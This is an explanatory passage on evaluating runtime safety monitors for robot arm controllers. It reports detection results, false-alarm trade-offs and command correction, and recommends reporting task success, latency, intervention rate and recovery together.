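The robot's protective stop set the movement command to zero and locked the joints, so it did not depend on the barrier network. It reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In most of the remaining failures, a fault pushed the arm out of the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated.

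With the monitor, the robot completed 10 tasks instead of 12. This drop looks small, but the faults had already prevented the robot from completing most of its tasks. Both lost tasks came from the runs with a 10 N push, a fault that never moved the arm out of the workspace, so stopping the robot in those runs had no safety benefit. In 30 runs without a fault, the monitor raised no alarms and the robot completed 26 tasks with or without it.

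These results used $\alpha = 10\%$ and a low early threshold, for which the formula gives a false-alarm limit of about 27%. The share of unsafe runs after stopping rose from 10.56% to 22.22% with a constant threshold and a limit of 10%, and to 36.11% with a high early threshold. Making early alarms harder to trigger therefore led to more unsafe runs.

The robot's update left π0.5's weights unchanged. It used three further runs per task and fault to estimate how the arm responded to commands, then adjusted later commands to compensate. For example, if a fault rotated every movement by 90 degrees, the update rotated the commands back. This restored many of the tasks that stopping could not, but it suits faults that stay the same from one run to the next.

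### What to report together

A detection score does not measure whether the alarm comes in time or whether the response helps. Cao, Song and colleagues also tested a monitor that reacted only to physical contact. It intervened on 9.7% of actions and left the hazard rate unchanged. Seventeen episodes that had previously succeeded now failed, and only two that had previously failed now succeeded.

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the safety gain together with task success, latency, intervention frequency and recovery. They note that a defence that always refuses to act can stop nearly every attack but is useless. For a reinforcement learning controller, the safety gain is the harm prevented, measured by running the controller from the same starting states and under the same disturbances with and without the safety component.

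The choice of repair can also affect task success and intervention rate. In the battery experiment with the both-terminals detector, holding still had a hazard rate of 3.6% and intervened on 20.6% of steps, while retreating had a hazard rate of 1.6% and intervened on only 2.0%. The arm that held still probably kept receiving the same unsafe command, and it completed only about a third as many tasks as the arm that retreated.

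Latency should include the time needed to respond as well as the computing time. The barrier monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step, but it had to collect evidence over many steps. In robot runs where the alarm came before an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. That was enough to lock a robot arm, but a vehicle might need longer to stop.

Recovery is the share of interventions after which the system safely resumes its task. After a protective stop, the robot does not recover until a person or another program restarts it. Researchers should measure all of this both in normal operation and with faults, because most alarms may be false when violations are rare.
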